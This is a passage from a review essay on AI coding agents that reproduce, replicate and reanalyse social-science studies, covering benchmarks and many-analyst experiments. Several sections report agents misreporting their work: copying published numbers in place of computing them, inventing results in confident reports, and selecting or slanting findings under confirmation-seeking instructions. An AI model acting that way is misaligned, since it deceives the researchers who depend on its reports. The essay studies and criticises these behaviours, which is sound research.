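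Copying results from the article is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use agents to check published work. A checker is valuable mainly for the papers that fail, and copying does the most damage in those cases. Suppose the night-poster team forgot to deposit the anger scores. An agent could take the 3-point gap from the abstract and report a successful reproduction even though the file is missing. One precaution is to have the agent run the code and save its output before it sees the article, then compare the numbers. The person responsible should also be able to trace each reported number to a line of output.

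The effect of the message is less clear. Alizadeh and colleagues compare Claude Code's 70.0% with the 100% it scored without the article, and attribute the fall to the wording. The proper comparison is with the second row, where the agents also had the article. On the ten tasks, Claude Code did slightly better with the message than with the article alone (70.0% against 63.3%), while Codex did much worse (60.0% against 90.0%). Opposite results for the two agents on only ten tasks are weak evidence that the wording itself caused more copying. The message did make Codex more persistent, reducing the share of all tasks it left unanswered from 12.2% with the article alone to 0.5%.

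### Judging whether a finding replicated

*ReplicatorBench* (Nguyen, Obadage and colleagues, 2026) can test whether an agent recognises a finding that fails on new data, which a reproduction benchmark can't do. It uses 39 studies that researchers had replicated for SCORE. The replication met the researchers' preset criteria for success in 20 of the studies and did not in the other 19, so an agent that always gives the same verdict is right only about half the time.

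The agent works through the same stages as the human team. It reads the original paper and one claim from it, extracts the details of the method and searches the web for suitable new data. It then preregisters a plan, runs the analysis and decides whether the result meets the criteria. A language model marks most of this work against the human team's documents, giving partial credit at 3,128 points across the 39 studies. Nguyen and colleagues treat those marks as approximate. The final verdict is easier to mark because it either matches the human team's or doesn't.

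The agents were worst at finding data. For the 19 studies whose new data were available online, the agent running GPT-5 found at least one required source for 12 and all of them for only three. The benchmark supplies the right data for the later stages, so this failure doesn't affect the verdicts. In real use, it would prevent most replications from starting.

With the data supplied, GPT-5 scored 95 out of 100 for carrying out the analysis but reached the same verdict as the human team for only 30 of the 39 studies (76.9%). GPT-5-mini matched 19, about what would be expected by chance. Running the code successfully did not always lead to the right verdict, partly because the agents translated code from R and other languages into Python. The translated scripts crashed less often, but some gave different numbers. When GPT-5 had to write the analysis without the human team's code, its plans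 improved but its verdicts got worse.

For comparison, SCORE's prediction markets had a median accuracy of 73%, and those forecasters had no new data to analyse. This suggests that 76.9% is a modest result for an agent that had the data and usually the code. However, the two sets of studies differ and both are small, so the comparison does not show that the agents' analysis added nothing. Some of the nine disagreements may also be due to errors in the human verdicts.

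### What the scores leave out

Benchmark results go out of date quickly. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested date from 2024 and 2025, and even those tested in SocSci-Repro-Bench have successors. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) gives the example of another benchmark, based on machine-learning competitions, where the best score rose from 17% in October 2024 to 64% in February 2026. It concludes that an older model's score is a poor guide to how well a newer one performs.

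Readers often can't tell how old a result is. Gringras (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, identified 18,574 papers that evaluated language models and found that the typical paper tested models already behind the best available at the time. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full gave the date of the test. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) points out that some claims age faster than others. A ranking of models can change with one new release, while a finding about how people use AI may remain informative for years. The 93.4% figure is the kind of claim that ages quickly. Newer models may also copy published answers less often, but confirming this would require testing them on more than ten tasks. The weakness in the scoring will remain as long as benchmarks give full credit for a number that the agent could have read in the article.

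The high scores also apply only to papers with complete materials, and SCORE's researchers could not get the data for most of the papers they looked into. Even with complete materials, an agent that repeated the night-poster team's Greenwich error would get full marks.

None of these benchmarks measures how an agent chooses between several defensible analyses. According to the Center for Open Science's *Benchmarking LLM Agents on Scientific Tasks* (2026), the team behind ReplicatorBench is now building a robustness benchmark to measure this. In most of the tests, the agent didn't have to design an analysis because the original researchers had already written the code. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) removed the code and had agents rebuild the analysis from the paper and the data, which also tests how fully the paper describes the analysis.

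## Rebuilding an analysis without the code, and what written reports leave out

An agent that has only the article and the data must write its own code, so it may avoid mistakes that rerunning the original code would repeat. In the night-poster study, an agent that noticed the Greenwich timestamps would convert them to local time, get a different gap, and expose the error.

A rebuild also tests the article. A capable agent with the right data and a full description of the methods should get the published result. If it doesn't, either the agent made a mistake or the article left out or misdescribed something the authors did. Suppose the team removed accounts with fewer than ten posts but wrote only that it removed inactive accounts. The agent sets the minimum at five posts and finds a gap of 2.2 points instead of the published 3. Five is a reasonable choice, and a human reader could easily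 have made it too. If the agent had happened to choose ten, the results would have matched and the omission would have gone unnoticed.

### Forty-eight papers rebuilt from their methods

In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had agents rebuild the results of 48 papers in economics and political science. The Institute for Replication had already reproduced all 48 in full with the original code, so a mismatch could not mean that this code failed to produce the published numbers.

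A language model read each article and described its methods without the results. The description covered the data, how the authors filtered records and constructed variables, and the regression behind each table. The model also copied the tables and blanked out the numbers. The agent received the description, the blank tables and the least processed data in the package, and wrote a Python script to fill in each table.

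The agents were not allowed to open the article or the original code. In early versions of the experiment, they could see the results and often copied them, as some agents did in SocSci-Repro-Bench. Kohler and colleagues therefore searched the logs for forbidden files and web addresses, and checked the scripts for results typed in by hand.

A program then compared the tables cell by cell. A number within 2% of the original earned an A, and one within 20% earned a B. The lowest grade for a number the agent produced was an E, which meant that the number differed from the original by 60% or more or had the wrong sign.

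Kohler and colleagues tested seven combinations of model and agent program, which got the sign right for between 75% and 91% of the regression coefficients. Guessing that every coefficient was positive would have been right for 68%. The best combination, GPT-5.4 in OpenCode, got more than 80% of its coefficients within 1.96 standard errors of the published value. This margin is generous, as the night posters' 3-point gap shows. Its p-value of 0.02 implies a standard error of about 1.3, so any rebuilt gap from 0.5 to 5.5 points would count as close.

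Whole tables were harder to reproduce. No combination earned an A on more than about a quarter of its tables, or an A or B on more than about 60%. These figures exclude missing numbers, and on average the agents failed to produce about a fifth of the coefficients.

Two of the agents rebuilt 20 of the papers three times each. More than 80% of the tables stayed within one grade across the three runs, but individual numbers were less stable. When Kohler and colleagues compared the same coefficient across two runs of the same agent, the estimates differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. One failed rebuild is therefore weak evidence against a paper. Several runs that agree with one another but not with the paper would be a better reason to examine the original code.

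### Tracing a mismatch to its cause

When numbers differed, another agent compared the original code with the rebuilt code to find the step that caused the mismatch. A language model then identified where the difference arose. The table applies the four main categories to the night-poster team's ten-post minimum.

| Cause | Hypothetical example |
|---|---|
| Missing data | The package has no record of how often each user posted |
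| The article | The code applies the minimum, but the article does not mention it |
| The extracted description | The article states the minimum, but the description omits it |
| The agent | The description states the minimum, but the agent's code ignores it |

The article was the most common cause, followed by the agent. The strongest agents' own errors were a fairly small part of the total.

In one study, the data identified political parties by number, and the article did not specify which number meant the Democrats. Claude Code wrongly assumed 100, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode correctly assumed 200. Another article reported an F-statistic, a measure used in testing regression models, without specifying which version. Claude Code used a standard routine, while GPT-5.4 in OpenCode worked out which version the article used. An omission shows up in these counts only when an agent guesses wrong,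 so the same articles look more complete when a better agent reads them.

Blaming the article for the party numbers is a little unfair. Few readers would want an article to list them, and a codebook in the replication package would have solved the problem. Some of the gaps attributed to articles are in the documentation of the data.

The attributions are also uncertain. Team members checked 53 of the differences and confirmed that 49 were meaningful, but they confirmed the assigned cause for only 33 of those 49. When two people judged the same 27 cases, they agreed on the cause in just 13. The results also varied by model. On a set of 334 differences, GPT-5.4 attributed 33% to the agent and Claude attributed 45%. The experiment gives good evidence that articles omit details needed to rebuild their results, but weaker evidence that these omissions cause more mismatches than the agents' own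 errors.

### Whether a methods section helps

Kohler and colleagues' agents always had a description of the methods. In *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences*, Holtdirk, Marcolongo and colleagues (2026) tested what happens without one, using 180 studies from SCORE, mainly in psychology, economics and political science. For each study, the agent received the data and a one-sentence claim, comparable to "people who post at night are angrier", and wrote code to test the claim without seeing the original code. Depending on the condition, it could read the whole article, the article without its methods section, or only the abstract.

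The table shows how often the average effect from five runs of Claude Opus 4.7 was close to the published effect, measured in Cohen's d. It covers the studies for which the agent produced a usable estimate (169 of the 180 with the full article).

| What the agent read | Within 0.05 of the original | Within 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Full article | 24% | 50% |
| Article without methods | 24% | 52% |
| Abstract only | 22% | 46% |

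Removing the methods section made almost no difference. Holtdirk and colleagues suggest that the agent relies mainly on the claim and the structure of the data, and that further detail has little influence once the agent has found one plausible way to connect them. The instructions probably contributed. The agent's task was to produce one reasonable analysis of the claim rather than reproduce the original analysis, so it had no strong reason to follow the methods section even when it had one.

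With the full article, Claude reached the original conclusion in 80% of the studies, GPT-5.5 in 81%, and GLM-5.1, a model with downloadable weights, in 83%. The test is easier than it sounds because the claims stated the original findings, so an agent that always answered "support" would have scored 100%. Claude does not seem to have simply agreed with the claims, since its score fell only to 77% when it was instructed to be sceptical.

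Matching the published effect sizes, by contrast, was an unfairly hard test for some of the studies. Where the original data were unavailable, Holtdirk and colleagues used data from a replication. Effects are often smaller in replications, so even a perfect analysis could miss the published value.

A fairer comparison covers 82 studies that SCORE's human analysts had also reanalysed, most of them with the original data. Claude's effect was within 0.05 of the original in 40% of these studies, and the average human effect was in 28%. With a wider margin of 0.20, the two were almost equal (65% and 66%). Claude agreed with the original conclusion in 95% of the studies, and the humans did in 83%.

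Holtdirk and colleagues rightly do not treat this as a win for the AI. The human analysts were free to choose their own methods, and the agent may have stayed closer to the article. Its effects correlated at 0.46 with the published effects but only 0.11 with those of the human analysts. Staying close to the article helps when checking whether the published number follows from the data, but is a drawback when checking robustness.

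### Seventy-two coefficients at five levels of information

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, looked at a single article in much more detail. They chose Brady and Finnigan's study of immigration and support for social policy, which the 73 human teams had also reproduced before designing their own tests. Claude Code and Codex tried to recover 72 coefficients from two of its tables. The agents always had the data, and each level added something to the one before:

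1. The research question
2. A description of the statistical model
3. The published results
4. The authors' code
5. The complete replication package and access to the web

An exact match required the same odds ratio and z-score (an estimate divided by its standard error) to three decimal places, and the same number of significance asterisks.

With the authors' code, both agents reproduced the published numbers. The only discrepancy was in the asterisks for one coefficient, which has a z-score of 2.458. The article prints two asterisks where its legend implies one, which looks like a misprint.

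Without the code, Claude Code matched fewer than 1% of the coefficients exactly at any level. Codex matched 1.1% when given the methods and 39.4% when also given the published results. The 39.4% averages runs that matched nearly everything with others that matched almost nothing. Alizadeh and colleagues think the successful runs may have recovered the calculation and rounding used by Stata, the program Brady and Finnigan had used. But the published results were in the folder, so Codex may also have adjusted its code in those runs until the numbers agreed.

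Matching to three decimal places is a strict standard, and the agents did much better on the sign and significance of each coefficient. Before they had the regression specification, Claude Code got both right for 68.6% of the coefficients and Codex for 77.8%. With it, they got both right for 92.5% and 97.8%. Describing the regression model helped here, unlike in Holtdirk and colleagues' experiment, probably because the agents were trying to repeat the original analysis.

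Alizadeh and colleagues trace much of the remaining mismatch to four choices that neither the article nor its supplement mentions:

- The 1996 survey stored a missing household income as 999,996. If one respondent in ten did not answer and the others averaged 30,000, leaving that code in the data would raise the average to about 127,000. An agent that spots the problem must still decide whether to drop these people or estimate their incomes.
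- Respondents outside the labour force, such as pensioners, needed a value for self-employment. Counting them as not self-employed keeps them in the regression, and treating the value as missing removes them.
- The 1996 survey had seven education categories, the 2006 survey had six, and the article used three. Someone who started university but never finished could go into either of the top two.
- The regression had a separate term for each country except one, which served as the reference. The article did not say which country that was.

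The authors' code settles all four. Without it, the choices differed between runs, and the number of respondents in an analysis varied by up to about 1,000.

Two items on this list are less convincing than the others. Changing the reference country normally changes the country terms but not the estimated effect of immigration. And Alizadeh and colleagues say their instructions told the agents how to group the education codes, so it is unclear why education remained a problem. But the instructions also supplied details missing from the article, such as how to match the country codes in the two surveys, so an agent with only the article would have had a harder time.

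The rebuild reproduced most of this article's qualitative findings despite the missing details. But those details matter to anyone looking for errors, because if the article gives an odds ratio of 1.13 and the rebuild gives 1.10, a reader can't tell from the numbers alone whether the authors made a mistake or just handled missing incomes differently.

### Silent decisions

The treatment of missing incomes is a silent decision, a choice that appears in the code but not in the written report. Balaji and colleagues used their software, ForkSCOPE, to measure how common such decisions are in analyses of the red-card question. They had 204 AI analyses produced by Bertran and colleagues and materials from 31 of the human teams, but only 19 of those teams had deposited a usable script.

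A language model divides each script into passages that contain an analytic decision and passages that do not, such as those that load files or draw plots. The software rejects the model's answer if it leaves out any line. The model also divides the written report into separate claims, then links each decision in the code to any claims that describe it. A decision with no linked claim is classed as silent, so the model does not have to predict what a report might omit.

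The software found 3,946 decisions in the 223 scripts, or about 18 per analysis. Between 7% and 9% of them were silent, which is one or two in a typical analysis.

Balaji and colleagues also found that about 64% of decisions could be recovered from the prose alone for the AI reports, and 53% for the human ones. Over a third of the decisions were therefore unrecovered, far more than the 7% to 9% that the reports didn't mention. A likely reason is that a report can mention a decision too vaguely for a reader to reconstruct it. For example, "We removed inactive accounts" is enough to link the report to a line of code that requires ten posts, but a reader couldn't get the number ten from that sentence.

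When a report mentioned a decision, its description matched the code 92% of the time for AI analyses and 85% for human ones. This doesn't show that AI agents document their work better than people, because there were only 19 human scripts, all the AI analyses came from one model, and the software was less reliable at recovering decisions from the human material. Balaji and colleagues also avoid drawing a clear comparison.

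The rate of silent decisions also depends on which model does the reading. When Balaji and colleagues replaced Claude Opus with Claude Sonnet, the rate roughly doubled, and they have not established which model was more accurate. As a safeguard, *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) has a model list the choices behind AI-written reports and support each with an exact quotation from the report or the log. This makes an invented link between a choice and the text easier to catch, though the model can still overlook a choice.

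A decision that sounds technical can have a large effect on the conclusion. In the AI analyses of red cards, the choice most strongly associated with the verdict was how the script calculated standard errors. The agents did not make this choice at random, so other choices they made alongside it may explain part of the association.

Published articles have the same problem. *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026) reassessed ten of them and found that many of the choices that most affected the results received little or no discussion. Where authors had explained an important choice, the data often supported it. Explicit reassurances were not always reliable, though. One article stated that its results did not change when the standard errors allowed for similarities among people assigned to a treatment together, but with that adjustment, every headline result lost significance on the authors' own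 data.

### Comparing articles with code automatically

If the code is available, an AI model can compare it with the article without rebuilding the analysis. Rainey found that models almost always catch mistakes such as code that treats a variance as a standard deviation. Models have done less well in larger tests. For *SciCoQA*, Baumgärtner and Gurevych (2026) collected 92 real discrepancies between papers and their code, and the best of 22 models found only 46.7% of them. The models had particular trouble with details that the paper omitted.

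*Dude* (2026) explains why omissions from a paper are hard to find. A model usually takes a statement from the paper and looks for the matching code. This can reveal that the code contradicts the statement or lacks the step, but it never leads to code that the paper does not mention. A model that starts from the code instead reports hundreds of trivial lines as if they were missing research claims. *Dude* has one agent start from the paper and another from the code, and they negotiate over which differences matter. This found more real discrepancies and raised fewer false alarms.

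Kohler and colleagues conclude that the code should be the authority on what researchers did, and the article should explain why. But the reasons for small decisions often appear in neither. Brady and Finnigan's code shows what they did with the value 999,996, but readers also need their reason to judge whether it was sensible. *Code availability is not enough* (2026) proposes recording an analysis as a sequence of decisions, each with its purpose, its rationale and the variables it uses and creates. An AI agent could write such a record as it works, though someone would still have to check it against the code.

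## Experiments in which many AI agents analyse the same data

Human many-analyst studies are slow and expensive. One finance study with 164 teams took about 27 person-years. An AI agent can finish a comparable analysis in under an hour for a few dollars, so researchers can now collect thousands of them. They can also give the same agent the same data again with one sentence of the instructions changed, an experiment that was never possible with people.

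### Three datasets and five attitudes

Bertran and colleagues collected 4,946 AI analyses of three questions. The first was the red-card question. The second was whether AI tools make programmers slower, which the agents analysed with data from a randomised trial. The third was whether people who watch more television news hold policy views that fit their declared ideology more closely, which they analysed with American election surveys. The agents ran on four models, two from Anthropic's Claude family and two from Alibaba's Qwen family.

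Every agent received the estimand in advance, so two agents could not disagree just because one reported an odds ratio and the other a difference in probabilities. The agents still had to choose how to clean the data, which control variables to include, which model to fit and how to calculate standard errors. The instructions came in five versions, each expressing a different attitude to the hypothesis.

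| Attitude | What the instructions added | Runs that failed the audit |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | The hypothesis is probably false | 21% |
| Neutral | Nothing | 23% |
| Favourable | The hypothesis is true, and a manuscript depends on it | 22% |
| Confirmation-seeking | Search exhaustively for the strongest defensible support | 53% |
| Strongly confirmation-seeking | Do this at all costs, and keep it out of the report | 57% |

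Agents with the last attitude supported the hypothesis more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for the programming trial. Results from the sceptical and favourable versions, which gave agents an expectation but did not order them to search, differed only modestly. Even among runs that passed the audit, some television-news estimates were positive and others negative.

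### What the auditor reads

The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model that also powered some of the analysts. It read each final report and the full transcript of the run, including commands, code and output. It scored the analysis on criteria such as whether it targeted the right estimand and whether the conclusion followed from the estimate. In all, 3,303 runs (67%) passed.

The auditor needed the transcript because some agents in pilot runs wrote confident reports of results they had invented, and others repeated the published red-card findings from memory. Such a report can look normal, with a plausible estimate, a confidence interval and a list of control variables. With the transcript, an auditor can look for the output that the number should have come from. Even with the transcript, the auditor did not reliably notice when an agent confused the direction of the effect, which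 happened in just under 1% of analyses. Bertran and colleagues corrected these cases with a simple program that compared signs.

The audit narrowed the gap between attitudes by rejecting more than half of the confirmation-seeking runs, often for searching through specifications or overstating the conclusion. Some of the gap remained because a sound analysis can still lean towards the desired answer. At every choice, a confirmation-seeking agent can take the option that favours a large difference between night and day posters. If all the options are defensible, an auditor has no good reason to reject the analysis, and the lean is visible only in comparison with other runs. Balaji and colleagues argue for comparing runs choice by choice instead of giving each script a single pass or fail.

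A user can also run 20 neutral agents and publish the result they like best. Each transcript would record an honest analysis without showing that the user chose among 20 results.

### The immigration question again

Alizadeh and colleagues had AI agents test whether immigration reduces support for social policy, a task that 73 human teams had already done. Claude Code (running Opus 4.7) and Codex (running GPT-5.5) each did it 20 times. In every run, the agent wrote a plan before analysing anything, carried it out and chose one of three verdicts: support, lack of support or not testable. The table compares the agents' estimates with those of 20 randomly drawn human teams. The percentages give each team or run equal weight.

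| | Human teams | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of estimates | 342 | 1,058 | 359 |
| Significantly negative, as the hypothesis predicts | 22.1% | 19.3% | 23.4% |
| Significantly positive | 19.4% | 3.8% | 15.8% |
| Not significant | 58.5% | 76.8% | 60.8% |

Claude Code produced about three times as many estimates as Codex, but many of them were repeated checks on one preferred specification. To measure variety, Alizadeh and colleagues recorded which of 174 possible decisions each specification included. For each pair of specifications, they divided the number of decisions the two shared by the number that appeared in at least one of them, so identical specifications score 1. The median score was about 0.45 among both the human specifications and Claude Code's, and 0.70 among Codex's. Claude Code's analyses were about as varied as the human ones, while Codex's were much more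 alike. Codex matched the human analyses only in the number of specifications, although Alizadeh and colleagues say that it matched human diversity.

Both agents' analyses also differed from those of the human researchers. In its main specification, Claude Code put the stock and the flow of immigrants into the same regression, which none of the 342 human models did. The human models also included 32 decisions that appeared in neither agent's models, one of which was to add countries such as Hungary, Poland and Latvia.

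The agents' estimates were nevertheless similar to the human ones. For jobs, unemployment and income redistribution, neither agent's estimates differed significantly. Both agents' estimates did differ from the human ones on a scale combining the six policies, and Claude Code's estimates for housing and health varied less. A non-significant difference does not prove that the distributions are the same, but there is no sign of a large disagreement. Two Claude Code runs and three Codex runs supported the hypothesis.

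### What a stated belief changes

Alizadeh and colleagues then repeated all 40 runs, this time telling the agent at the start that it was a social scientist who believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policies and therefore favoured tougher immigration laws. The average estimate barely changed, from −0.008 to −0.007 for both agents. The number of supportive verdicts rose from two to five for Claude Code and from three to four for Codex, changes small enough to be due to chance. Some methods also changed, with Claude Code tending to include more countries, for example, but these changes did not match the differences between anti-immigration human teams and the others.

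*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) points the other way, using the same survey data. Miao and colleagues gave Claude Code agents running Sonnet 4.6 either a pro-immigration or an anti-immigration belief and told all of them to analyse the data rigorously. The two groups' reported estimates differed by 0.020 on average, or 2 percentage points of support for each 1-point rise in the immigrant share. The paper describes this as 72% of the gap between human researchers with opposing views, though Auspurg and Brüderl's reanalysis makes it doubtful that ideology caused the human gap. More convincingly, the two groups still reported different effects, each leaning towards its assigned belief, when they analysed data in which Miao and colleagues had randomly broken the link between immigration and attitudes.

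Differences in design probably explain much of the conflict. In the study by Miao and colleagues, each agent fitted ten models in each of ten rounds, looking at the results between rounds, and then picked one of the 100 to report. The gap between the results of agents given opposing beliefs was near zero in the first round, grew as the agents explored, and widened again when they picked. Alizadeh and colleagues required a plan before any analysis and averaged every estimate from every run, so they could not detect a biased choice of headline result. They also compared one belief with no belief, which is a smaller contrast than two opposing beliefs. A stated belief seems to matter most when the agent sees results before deciding what to report.

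This can happen without an obvious error, when agents respond to the same result in different but reasonable ways. In the logs, two agents with opposite beliefs found nearly the same negative association between immigration and support. The anti-immigration agent treated it as evidence for the hypothesis. The pro-immigration agent suspected that it reflected other differences between countries and decided to compare each country with itself over time.

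Reviewers did not catch the problem. An AI reviewer found no major error in 86% of 160 final analyses across four research questions. In a sample of 40, at least two of three human reviewers with doctoral-level training in statistics or related fields passed 78%, although these reviewers often disagreed. The AI and human reviewers both read a summary about as detailed as a published article, so they could not see the other 99 models.

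### How verdicts changed while estimates stayed the same

In a third version of the immigration experiment, Alizadeh and colleagues told the agents to explore "alternative analytically defensible approaches" and select the results closest to the hypothesis.

| | Estimates significantly negative | Runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, original instructions | about 19% | 2 of 20 |
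| Claude Code, told to select | 26% | 18 of 20 |
| Codex, original instructions | 23% | 3 of 20 |
| Codex, told to select | 25% | 5 of 20 |

Claude Code's estimates changed so little that the difference could be due to chance, but its verdicts nearly reversed. Anyone who looked only at a specification curve would have concluded that the instruction had almost no effect.

An agent's verdict on a hypothesis depends on the rule for reaching it as well as on the estimates. Suppose an agent tests all six policies and estimates that immigration has a negative effect on five of them, but only two of those effects are significant. If the plan required four significant negative effects, the hypothesis fails. Without a rule in the plan, the agent can call the hypothesis supported because five of the six effects are in the expected direction.

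Under the original instructions, 11 of Claude Code's 20 plans contained an explicit rule, and both supportive verdicts came from the nine runs without one. When Claude Code was asked for supportive results, 12 plans had no rule, and at least ten of those runs ended in a supportive verdict. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that Claude Code mostly avoided setting a rule and seldom relaxed one it had set.

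Missing rules cannot be the whole explanation. Of the 20 runs, 18 ended in support, so at least six of the eight runs with a rule did too. Strict rules that required a certain number of significant effects had become rarer, and only two of the 20 conclusions quoted a rule from the plan, compared with ten before. In one run, the main test in the plan was not significant, so the agent relied on a looser count of results. A rule gives little protection if the agent writes it under the same pressure and nobody checks whether the agent applied it.

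Codex's results are further evidence that a missing rule gives an agent room to slant its conclusion but doesn't determine whether it will. None of Codex's 20 original plans had an explicit rule, yet it supported the hypothesis only three times. About a quarter of its estimates were significantly negative, which was enough for a one-sided account. The instruction led Codex to use more rules that a significant effect of either the stock or the flow could satisfy, but few of its verdicts changed. The experiment cannot show whether Codex's resistance came from the model's training, the agent program or the wording of the instruction.

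Newer models can also obtain correct results and then misjudge what they show. *NIBench* (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra on questions about brain scans. It traced errors to how the agents weighed evidence after they had obtained reproducible results. In one run, the agent emphasised that 94% of its specifications gave significant results, although its confidence interval included zero. All the specifications used the same participants, so they were not independent evidence.

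### Choosing a model and prompt to label text

The agents in these experiments received data that someone had already collected and coded. In computational social science, a language model often also creates the data, for instance by labelling thousands of texts as angry or calm. The choice of model and the wording of the prompt can each change the later result.

Suppose 20% of day posts and 20% of night posts are angry. A model labels every angry post correctly but also mislabels 5% of the calm day posts and 10% of the calm night posts as angry, perhaps because people swear more casually at night. It will then label 24% of day posts and 28% of night posts as angry. Although the model labels 94% of posts correctly, this false difference is statistically significant with 1,000 posts in each group (p = 0.04), and adding more posts would tend to lower the p-value further.

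Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Hacking*, measured how often such errors change a conclusion. They had 18 models do 37 labelling tasks with several prompts each, which produced 13 million labels. The tasks came from social science datasets that already had human labels. They then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between two groups of texts, such as Conservative and Labour manifestos, first with the human labels and then with each set of model labels. They counted a conclusion as wrong if the model's labels created a significant difference, missed one or reversed one.

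The error rate was about 31% for the most capable models and 50% for the smallest. Each figure averages the error rate for hypotheses where the human labels showed a significant difference and the rate for those where they did not. This measure makes the models' labels look somewhat worse than they are, because a change from p = 0.04 to p = 0.06 counts as a wrong conclusion. Error rates approached 70% for results close to the significance threshold. But many errors were not marginal. In 68.3% of the cases with a real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference in the opposite direction.

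Deliberate manipulation would be easy. For 94.4% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced one. With 18 models and five to seven prompts per task, a researcher could try about a hundred combinations. The published article would name one model and one prompt, and both would look reasonable.

Human labels offer some protection against false positives. When Baumann and colleagues used only 100 human-labelled texts and ignored the model's labels, about 10% of the null hypotheses gave false positives. The rate was 30% to 40% when they combined human and model labels without a correction. But small samples miss real effects, and statistical corrections for the model's errors had a similar drawback. The models were GPT-4o and others of its period. Current ones probably make fewer mistakes, but those mistakes can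 still mislead if they are more common in one group than in the other.

### Disagreement without any pressure

Agents disagree even when nobody tells them what attitude to take. In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 Claude Code agents ten years of trading records for a large American stock fund and asked six questions, including whether daily trading volume had changed. Ninety agents measured volume in dollars and found that it rose by about 6.1% a year. The other 60 counted shares and found that it fell by about 4.6% a year. Both answers are right, because investors traded fewer shares but the price of each share roughly doubled over the period.

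Within each group the agents nearly agreed, and the middle half of their estimates spanned no more than 0.25 percentage points. The choice between dollars and shares explained 95% of the variation, whereas the recorded decisions in the human immigration study explained very little of the variation there. The question clearly left open whether to measure trading volume in dollars or shares, and specifying one would have removed nearly all the disagreement.

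Gao and Xiao then had AI reviewers criticise each report. Although 42% of the agents changed a measure in response, the spread of the estimates stayed about the same. Next, each agent read the five highest-rated reports, of which two measured volume in shares, two in dollars and one by the number of trades. Of the 90 agents that had used dollars, 78 switched to shares, while 41 of the 60 that had used shares switched to dollars. Nothing they had read gave them a good reason to switch. For another question, the top reports mostly used the same measure, and nearly all the agents adopted it. Agreement between agents that have read one another's work may therefore be mere imitation. Gao and Xiao had to isolate the agents from the start, because in trial runs some had looked at other agents' files.

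### Uniform methods and selective reporting

The experiments provide evidence for two seemingly opposite concerns that researchers have raised about AI agents. One is that agents will make research uniform, because thousands of people will rely on a few models with the same tendencies. The other is that agents will give people more freedom to pick the result they want.

All 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents fitted a trend by regression. In the earlier finance experiment, 58% of the human teams calculated relative changes from one period to the next, which was the most common approach. The agents' instructions asked for an average change per year, which may have encouraged them to use regression, and the two experiments used different data.

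Uniformity is not always harmful. The economist Albert Menkveld, who led the human experiment, later helped to compare its 164 results with 158 from AI. In *AI "Errors"* (2026), Menkveld reports that some human estimates of the yearly change were below −100,000%, while the AI results had no such extremes. Menkveld considers this difference benign because it removes a bias in the human results. If agents share a bad habit, however, it will not show up as disagreement between them, and readers may mistake their agreement for confirmation.

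Users can also select a result when agents use similar methods. The 150 agents all relied on trend regressions, and a user could still have chosen between a rise of 6.1% and a fall of 4.6%. Miao and colleagues ran about 100 specifications in one run, which took roughly 15 minutes and cost $1.68. For now, the evidence for selection is stronger than the evidence for harmful uniformity. In several experiments, changing only the instructions changed the conclusions, whereas the amount of variety depended heavily on the agent and the question.

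### What repeated runs of one model can show

Twenty runs of one model are not equivalent to 20 independent analysts, because they share whatever preferences the model has. If any two runs have a correlation of ρ in the errors they make, the average of n runs is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent analysts. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 runs are worth 1.9 analysts, and no number of runs is worth more than two. Nobody knows the correlation for a new question, and it could be much lower or higher than this.

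The trading study shows that even a large majority of agents can be misleading. Among the agents running Anthropic's Opus 4.6, 80% measured volume in dollars, so the majority answer would have been that trading grew. Gao and Xiao later gave the same task to 35 Codex agents, and *When AI Analysts Disagree* reports that 34 of them measured volume in shares. The Claude agents that used shares had found that trading fell.

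Using several models therefore helps more than adding runs of the same one. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) found that results varied even between runs with identical settings, and it recommends doing many runs and using models from at least two providers. Models from different providers may still share blind spots. In the immigration experiment, Claude Code's specifications were more like Codex's than like the human teams'.

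There are limits to what researchers can infer by comparing people with agents. Miao and colleagues propose the m-value, which measures how unusual a reported result is among defensible analyses of the same data. They find the share of analyses with results at least as high as the reported one and the share with results at least as low, then double the smaller share. They compared human researchers' results on immigration with those from 4,392 AI-generated specifications that had passed review. Of the human results, 13.5% had an m-value below 0.05, compared with the 5% expected if they were typical of the AI group. Miao and colleagues see this as a sign of selective reporting.

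A simpler possible explanation is that people use a wider range of methods than the agents do. About a fifth of the human specifications used methods that never appeared among the AI ones. Rebuilding the comparison group with Codex gave similar m-values, but this shows only that the two agents agree. The human teams also had little reason to be selective, because they were promised authorship whatever they found.

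Repeated runs are more useful for finding the choices that a question or a methods section leaves open. Bertran and colleagues gave agents one human team's written specification from the red-card study and let them decide everything it did not mention. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's original result, which suggests that the undocumented choices made little difference. But the estimates could also have clustered because the model filled every gap in the same way. A wide spread would have been stronger evidence, because it would have shown that the description allowed different answers.

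Gao and Xiao concluded from their 150 agents that most additional runs repeat the same few choices. In *When AI Analysts Disagree*, they instead have one agent list the possible choices and a separate agent reject the indefensible ones before anyone sees a result. The first agent listed between 138 and 266 options per paper. This method avoids much of the repetition, but an option that no agent thinks of goes untested unless someone who knows the field adds it.

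## Whether AI agents search for significant results, and how to correct for it

In most experiments so far, agents that leaned towards an answer had received a belief or an instruction that pointed to it. Few researchers would write such an instruction. A more common risk is that someone asks an agent for an interesting result and gets one, with a p-value that isn't corrected for the other analyses the agent tried.

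### Asking an agent for significance

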